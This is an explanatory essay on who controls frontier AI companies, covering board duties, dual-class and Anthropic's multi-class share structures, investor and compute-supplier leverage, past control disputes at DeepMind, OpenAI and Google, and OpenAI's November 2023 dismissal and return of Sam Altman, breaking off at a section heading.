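# Who controls a frontier AI company: boards, investors and government security agencies

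## Who decides what in a company that builds frontier AI?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini and is a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Legally, these are fairly ordinary businesses with directors, a chief executive, staff and shareholders, and most of the rules that divide power among those people also apply to other companies.

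The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic added some unusual features to their companies' governance because they worried that the pursuit of profit would crowd out caution about a dangerous technology. The cloud and chip firms that supply computing power, and the defence and intelligence agencies that buy the models, also have influence over these companies, though they have no place in the organisation chart.

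### The board and its duty

The board is the group of directors with legal authority over a company. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the directors manage the company or supervise the people who do. They act by majority vote, and no director can give orders alone. They hire and dismiss the chief executive, issue shares, and must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it.

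Directors delegate nearly everything else to the executives, who at a frontier AI company choose what to train, how much computing to use, when to release a model and to whom. No general rule of company law requires executives to ask the board before a release. Directors also learn about most of these choices from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Shareholders elect directors, vote on a short list of fundamental changes and can sue, but they cannot instruct management.

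Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the organisation they serve. They must inform themselves before deciding and must not put their own interests first. Whose benefit they should pursue depends on the organisation's legal form. In an ordinary corporation it is the shareholders' benefit, and Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) accordingly describes the company's governance as "designed to promote long-term shareholder value creation".

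A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic is one. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose and may not take a share of the earnings, and a state attorney general polices them.

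The public benefit form changes less than its name suggests. Delaware's statute treats the balancing duty as met if the directors were informed and disinterested and reached a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance, so people harmed by the company's products cannot. Courts also give the directors of ordinary corporations wide latitude, so a disinterested board at Alphabet could probably defend holding back a product for the sake of the company's long-run value. The public benefit form mostly gives directors permission to weigh interests other than those of shareholders. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation in February 2026, complained that the board itself decides how to weigh the competing interests and what to report about them. If so, who picks a company's directors matters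 more than whether it has the public benefit form.

Since a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, above a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns 26% of the Group's stock, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, but it appoints all of the Group's directors. An article in The Conversation concludes that the nonprofit has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. That seems wrong, or at least it confuses the Foundation's financial stake with its power, which comes from its right to appoint directors.

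His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves, because all but one of the directors sat on both boards when he wrote. He prefers older arrangements in which a nonprofit also held most of the equity. When the Californian health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a foundation.

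### Votes without money, money without votes

By default, each share carries one vote and an equal portion of the profits. A company's charter can instead create share classes, each with its own voting and economic rights, and most companies that build frontier AI have done so.

Alphabet uses the common form of unequal voting shares. Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Class B shares hold 58.83% of the voting power, according to a prospectus supplement (Alphabet, 2026). They turn into Class A when their owner sells them, so an outsider cannot buy the extra votes. The co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about 52% of all votes, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal against the arrangement from PRI, a network of institutional investors.

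Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Muse models, works in much the same way. A similar proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, states that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds more than 61% of the votes. Meta's own figures support this. Meta (2026) reported that 1.76 billion Class A and 342 million Class B shares took part in its annual meeting in May, together 92.19% of the voting power. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they account for about 61% of all the company's votes. Barchart (2026) reported that every proposal from outside investors failed at that meeting, and it is hard to see how any could have passed without Zuckerberg's support.

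SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. It gives its founder more control than Meta does. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk owned 93.6% of Class B and held 85.1% of the total vote when the company filed in May, according to investingLive (2026). Only a Class B vote can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so SpaceX's board lacks a board's most basic power, dismissing the chief executive. Pension funds objected that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself, Fortune (2026) reported.

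Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, has separated votes from money most thoroughly:

- **Class A** is what the public buys. It has one vote per share and a normal claim on profits.
- **Class N** has the same claim on profits and no ordinary vote. Strategic business partners are its main holders.
- **Class T** is a single share with no claim on profits. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that uses it to elect a majority of the directors.
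- **Class F** is another single share without a claim on profits. It belongs to a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters.
- **Class E** goes to employees other than the co-founders, for votes on a few limited matters only.

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, or 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together with the Class F share, these holdings let the founders cast roughly 61% of general votes if they all agree. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven can decide how to vote the Class F share. Amazon and Google each held a stake worth over $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But both receive Class N shares,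 which carry no votes, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and it exempts such companies from some rules on independent directors. SpaceX and Anthropic both qualify. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

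### Power by contract, and power by leaving

Investors without a vote can still influence a company through their contracts. Typical terms let investors veto a sale of the company, see its accounts, recover their money before other owners or license its technology. OpenAI provides two examples, both reported by The Conversation. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2024 in return for a capped share of future profits, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. In late 2024, a group of investors supplied $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. Those investors could not order the directors to restructure, but refusing would have left OpenAI with the debt.

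Suppliers of computing power have a similar hold. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by the time it listed, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Some of the sellers are also its shareholders. According to Wall Street Journal figures reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon's cloud business $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic also buys computing from a competitor, SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

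Staff have informal power because they can threaten to resign together. Much of a frontier AI company's value lies in what a few thousand people know, and competitors would readily hire many of them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and, by its own figure, more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee. If a large group left, the directors may be left running a company with little of its value. OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023 after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

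Equity gives staff a motive to make such a threat. Staff at a private company usually hold shares or options they can turn into cash only at a listing or a tender offer, an organised sale to new investors, so they stand to lose money from any decision that frightens buyers away. A listing changes this somewhat. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and people who have already cashed out can better afford to leave. It is unclear whether they would use that freedom to push for more caution or more speed.

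### Who appoints the directors at five companies

| Company | Who appoints and removes directors | Who holds the deciding vote | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat on OpenAI Group's board | A majority of the Foundation's own directors, who choose their successors | The Conversation, February 2026, on the agreement of October 2025 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats; Class F and Class A holders for the other three | The trustees for the board's majority; any four of the seven co-founders for the rest | Anthropic, October 2026; The Tech Portal, November 2026 |
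| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, who elect all ten Alphabet directors each year and can remove them without cause | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Alphabet, April 2026; PRI |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Class A and Class B voting together | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, May 2026; PRI |
| SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026 | Class B holders for a majority of seats; Class A and Class B together for the remainder | Elon Musk, in both votes | SpaceX, June 2026 |

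The Anthropic row carries a qualification, since thezvi reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

### Following one decision: whether to delay a model

Suppose a company's testers find that a newly trained model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and they report this to the executives. Most frontier AI companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before release, but the company wrote those rules and can rewrite them. The chief executive can also hold the model back. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, and to resist business and political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise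 describes his own intentions and would not bind a successor.

The board can forbid a model release that the chief executive wants, or order one that he wants to delay, and everywhere except SpaceX it can dismiss him for refusing. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors, can also require safeguards up to and including a halt to a release, and the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not money, on safety questions. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, but the company describes its role as assisting the full board in overseeing legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, which falls short of a veto over a model.

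Those who choose the directors also have some control. Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly or order a delay to a release, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can replace the four directors it elects, and those four can outvote the other three. But replacing directors takes time, and a release can happen in an afternoon. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees receive advance notice of certain key board actions, which helps only if the decision reaches the board.

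At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, choose the directors, so either man could soon replace a board that insisted on delaying a release against his wishes. Either could also delay a release himself, because no coalition of outside shareholders can force him to go ahead. Alphabet falls in between, because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, lacks a controlling vote, while Page and Brin, who have one, sit on the board.

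Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares or sue. A suit over a delayed release would be weak against any of these boards and weakest against that of a public benefit corporation, particularly Anthropic, which has already warned investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Suppliers and lenders cannot order a release either, but the company must keep paying them. Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months average roughly $190 million a day. Its older models would keep earning money during a delay and it has a great deal of cash, so it could probably afford to wait a few weeks, but perhaps not a year if competitors released models in the meantime.

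Staff can push against a release by refusing to ship it, or push for one by leaving for a company that will. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold OpenAI to the terms it accepted in 2025. The Pentagon has no vote on any company's release schedule, but it can buy from other suppliers. It can also designate a company a supply-chain risk, a finding that the company's products endanger national-security systems, which shuts it out of defence work.

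## How did disputes over control of AI projects end before 2023?

Google and OpenAI went through four disputes over control of AI work between 2014 and 2021. The disputes at DeepMind and OpenAI were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. The founders of both labs expected AGI to be powerful enough that its ownership would matter a great deal, so they fought over board seats and job titles long before they had much to sell. Google's staff fought over a contract with the Pentagon.

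### DeepMind asks Google for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a small London company, in January 2014. As part of the sale, founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman got Google to promise to set up a safety and ethics board for their technology. DeepMind later declined to reveal who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it constrained Google. In October 2017 DeepMind also started an AI ethics research team, which could only study and advise.

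DeepMind's founders negotiated for years with its owner, Google, over a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that one option was a partial spin-out. Another was the legal form that nonprofit groups use. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021).

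DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. They had sold the company, so its owner could refuse any restructuring. If the promise of 2014 was a term of the sale, the people best placed to enforce it now worked for the company that had made it. DeepMind also relied on its owner's computers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to colleagues in July 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from Google Brain, Google's in-house AI lab, for its Go-playing program AlphaGo. He had also heard that heavy use by Google Brain reduced DeepMind's quotas. The figures may be off, since they come from a competitor's email, which OpenAI (2024) published. But needing its owner's machines for its largest experiments would have made it hard for DeepMind to leave.

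DeepMind's founders had asked for protection from control by one company, but Hassabis told staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the talks were over. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The Journal relied on unnamed sources for its account of the plans, so few details are available about what Google refused or why.

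In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, hoping to respond faster to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The merger ended any realistic prospect of DeepMind separating from Google. Hassabis, who had sought more independence from Google, became head of the combined lab and now runs the company's main AI effort, but Alphabet can remove him.

### Musk and his co-founders at OpenAI

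Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were among the founders who launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to DeepMind. In June 2015 Altman had proposed that a foundation should own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide the hard cases. In October he suggested a small safety board as a "second key" for any dangerous release. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. These exchanges appear among the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

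Most of Musk's influence came from his money. Before OpenAI's launch, he urged the others to announce a $1 billion commitment instead of $100 million and offered to cover whatever other donors did not, according to emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He eventually gave $38 million, as he admitted on the witness stand (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). That was still most of what OpenAI had, and Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk's surprise at having supplied 70% of the cash. OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's lawsuit.

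By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would be enough. Sutskever told Musk in June that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he proposed growing from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million plus $5–6 million over the following year, with hardware spending rising exponentially after that. He thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. According to OpenAI, all four founders agreed that summer that the next step should be a for-profit company. Notes of a September call support this account of Musk's position. He spoke of moving to a "B-corp", the founders' name for a public benefit corporation, and of keeping the nonprofit in some form.

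Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could not agree on who would control the new company. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, the chief executive's post and the right to appoint four directors, with one seat for each of the others. Brockman and Sutskever were at first willing to give him the equity. In September 2017 they proposed an ownership table that gave Musk 51.20% and each of the other three 11.01%.

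Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people, and that with 16 directors he would have a quarter of the influence. But under the rules in the same email, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's four appointees could have stopped the board from growing beyond the first seven seats, where they had a majority. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also recalled that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control when Musk died, Musk said he might pass it to his children.

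In August, Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who carried messages between the two sides, recorded the one condition Brockman and Sutskever would not give up: no one person could have absolute control of AGI, and Musk had to fall to a minority position after two or three years, whatever happened to the others. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever, who had been close to a final commitment the day before, emailed Musk and Altman to say they had made a mistake. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also had doubts about Altman, and said they did not understand why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later, telling them to leave or to carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding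 it until they firmly committed to stay. His money manager had already held back the usual quarterly donation of $5 million in August, and Musk told him to keep holding it.

Musk could not make the researchers work for a company he controlled, and they could not make him fund the nonprofit. In October Zilis relayed Musk's terms for supporting the nonprofit again: two more board seats for himself, and promises from Brockman and Sutskever to stay for a set period and not to recruit colleagues if they later left. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI's lawyer established in cross-examining Zilis that they never accepted.

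Musk next proposed that OpenAI become a subsidiary of Tesla. OpenAI recalls that he offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which would grow exponentially. Zilis testified that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever turned him down, Techzine reported. She also testified that a Tesla board seat for Altman had been "on the table", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left OpenAI's board in February and told staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

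Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it. The main emails match the trial exhibits, and parts of the record are awkward for both sides. Musk was a director of OpenAI, with a fiduciary duty to it, when he hired its researcher Andrej Karpathy for Tesla in June 2017, and he joked that "the OpenAI guys" would want to kill him. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in the September email that the prospect of financial return had driven their decisions. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit and then convert it three months later.

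Musk testified that his co-founders had gone back on their agreement and wanted as many of the shares as possible for themselves. OpenAI says the notes show the co-founders deciding not to make a promise they might break. OpenAI's reading fits that passage better, but the notes also show that the co-founders still wanted a for-profit company without Musk. The jury in Musk's lawsuit found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so it did not settle the matter.

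When Musk left, OpenAI lost its main donor, though he kept paying its office rent until 2020. Altman testified that the exit also raised doubts about whether OpenAI could raise money without him. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically, and told it to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' profits. Microsoft and other investors later gained influence through this arm, which the founders had created after refusing to give Musk control.

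### The group that left to found Anthropic

Altman took over OpenAI after Musk left. Dario Amodei, a researcher who had joined in 2016, agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He later learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him as leader if he did a bad job. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima and based on interviews with people at both companies and others close to their leaders.

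In their account, the 2020 split grew out of several years of quarrels. In 2017 Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee's contributions, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. Later that year Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei regarded a sale to Russia or China as close to treason and considered quitting. He and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, later kept Brockman off the project that produced the GPT language models. In early 2020 Altman accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied.

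Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to persuade him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. The reporting demand was partly about governance, because a research chief who reports to the directors can tell them about a safety problem without going through the chief executive. It would also have freed Amodei from reporting to a chief executive he distrusted. The demand was not met, and Amodei left with his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues.

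OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The statement quoted him thanking Altman and did not mention a dispute. In a memo during his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei distinguished market companies, which try to do good by building and selling products, from public good companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. In a June 2026 interview reported by Business Today (2026), he said there was no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

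These explanations are compatible, and principle and personality probably both mattered. The memo Amodei wrote at the time supports his claim that he disagreed about the company's purpose. But his quarrels with Brockman and his complaints about credit also began well before he left, and most of the recent accounts appeared while the two companies were competing for investors.

Dario Amodei had no formal control over OpenAI's direction. He had written most of the charter that commits the company to developing AI safely, according to TIME, and his sister Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on its board, but neither gave him a vote. However, a team that had built GPT-2 and GPT-3 was willing to follow him. Amodei's group founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships.

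### Google's staff and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses drone footage. The contract was part of an effort by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to break into government sales, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Most employees learned of the contract only in March 2018, when it became public. The Intercept (2019) reported that several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against it.

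By mid-April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract (Fortune, 2018). The count reached about 4,000, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). Google maintained that the work was "non-offensive". Management, and ultimately Page and Brin, decided which customers to take, and the signatories had no formal say.

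Greene conceded in stages. At a staff meeting in April she apologised for signing the contract before Google had ethical guidelines, and promised that Google would do no similar work until it had them. On 1 June she told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) noted that Google did not cancel the work already under way or promise to refuse other military AI contracts.

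A week later Google published AI principles and promised not to build many kinds of weapons and surveillance technology or anything "likely to cause overall harm". Kelleher (2018) fairly objected to this wording in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, since Google itself would judge what counted as overall harm. The bigger weakness was that nobody outside management had any say over changes to the principles. In February 2025 Google deleted the commitments on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

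By May 2026 Google had gone ahead with a new Pentagon deal despite strong opposition from employees. A researcher critical of the deal told Fortune (2026) that protest had become harder because automation was cutting headcounts across the industry. The researcher hoped at most to push Google to be more open about the contract. One person's impression is weak evidence about the whole workforce, but the outcome did differ from that in 2018.

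### Formal power and what decided each case

| Dispute | Who held formal power | What decided it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and Google, 2014–2021 | Google, later Alphabet, as owner | Ownership, reinforced by DeepMind's need for Google's computers | No autonomy; merger into Google DeepMind in 2023 |
| OpenAI's founders, 2017–18 | The nonprofit's board, with Musk as co-chair | Brockman and Sutskever's refusal of Musk's terms; Musk's refusal to keep funding them | Musk left in February 2018; OpenAI created a capped-profit arm in 2019 |
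| Amodei's group at OpenAI, 2020 | Altman as chief executive, under the nonprofit's board | The group's ability to leave together and start again elsewhere | Amodei's group founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Google staff and Project Maven, 2018 | Google's management | Resignations, petitions and bad publicity | Contract lapsed in March 2019; weapons pledge of 2018 deleted in 2025 |

No board vote is publicly known to have settled any of these disputes. People mostly got their way by withholding money, agreement or work that the other side needed. The DeepMind founders did worst because they had the least to withhold. They had already sold their company and would have had to find another source of computing if they left.

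The outcome also depended on the size of the request. Google could drop Maven and keep its staff, its cloud business and the freedom to take other military contracts, but giving DeepMind real independence would have meant giving up control of a lab it had bought. OpenAI's researchers could turn down their largest donor in 2017 partly because he was only a donor, and OpenAI did not yet have shareholders who would lose money if they refused.

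The Maven protesters won a policy that Google kept the right to change. Amodei's group wrote its preferences into the legal form of a new company, which is harder to undo, but this gave them no influence over the company they had left.

In a September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever rejected Musk's view that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They argued that a company on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Events up to 2021 mostly supported Musk's view, as did the staff revolt that restored Altman in 2023. Google's new Pentagon deal is some evidence for Brockman and Sutskever's view.

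Departures also changed the balance of power at OpenAI. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever credited OpenAI's early success to Musk and Altman counterbalancing each other. Musk left in 2018 and Amodei in 2020, so OpenAI lost two of the people most able to oppose Altman and relied increasingly on the nonprofit's directors to check him.

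## Why could OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive but not keep him out?

By 2023 only the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who had no duty to earn money for investors, could formally overrule Sam Altman. They dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who voted against him had lost their seats.

### Four votes out of six

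OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or warning. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority was five votes. Three members then left, including Shivon Zilis. Altman told her in February 2023 that she had to leave because news had spread that Musk, the father of her children, was starting a competing AI project. With six directors left, a majority was four votes.

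Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. The three directors who did not work for OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, held only half of the board's seats, so removing Altman required all three of their votes plus Sutskever's.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Vote | Afterwards |
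|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | Returned as chief executive; rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | None | Returned as president, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | To dismiss | Left the board; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | To dismiss | Stayed on the board |
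| Helen Toner | Strategy director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre | To dismiss | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | To dismiss | Left the board |

### Six days in November

Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that the four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, in a document that also named Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Altman found out on a video call around noon on Friday, five to ten minutes before the decision took effect. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. Management then told staff in a memo that the reason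 was not "malfeasance", but offered no other explanation.

On Saturday the investors Microsoft and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares, began pushing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign so that he could come back, then let the deadline pass. At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that its collapse would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that letting the company collapse would be consistent with the mission.

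That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would run the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. He testified that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and two other senior executives wanted a new board. The directors looked for a new chief executive, and at least two candidates reportedly turned them down before Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, accepted. In a statement that day, the directors stood by their decision and wrote that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.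 Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

Microsoft responded on Monday by hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and offered to take on every OpenAI employee. OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and the two men came back. Of about 770 employees, 745 signed, and Field gives a later total of more than 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

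The two sides reached a settlement on Tuesday, and Altman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a temporary three-member board that also included D'Angelo and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later.

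### What the directors had against Altman

Most of the directors' reasons came out under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026 and ended without a ruling on whether the dismissal was justified.

Sutskever made the longest written case against Altman, a 52-page memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the court he had collected evidence for about a year. His October 2025 deposition suggests he was less methodical. In it, he said he had wanted Altman out for at least a year, but wrote the memo because the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent it to those three directors by a form of disappearing email, but not to Altman, because he thought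 Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had put her complaints to Altman on 30 September 2022, in a document that only he could open. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, that priorities kept changing, and that the company's main goal had become $100 million of revenue, however it got there. She also asked him to raise his concerns with her directly rather than through others. In her deposition she stood by her complaints and called them "completely management related".

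Murati's sworn testimony went further than her memo. According to TimesLIVE, when a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that he told one person one thing and someone else the opposite.

Toner and McCauley were more concerned with how Altman dealt with the board. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to the courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, who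 was still a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Toner has also complained that Altman did not tell the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

McCauley explained that she had joined OpenAI's nonprofit board thinking it could resist pressure from investors, but that its directors could do so only if the executives kept them informed. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her saying that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them. She also described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour, and heard that others in the company were copying his dishonesty. Few of her examples are public, so her account is harder to check than Toner's complaint about ChatGPT.

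The complaint closest to safety concerned OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed new models before their public release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip this review. Sutskever's memo included what looks like the same episode, about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. But Sutskever had heard the story only from Murati and had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

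Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described the matter as a release without any safety review and asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer concerns a director's duty and is not evidence of what happened. Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman misled her about the lawyers, but it does not establish that anyone released an unreviewed model.

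### Altman's answers and the unpublished review

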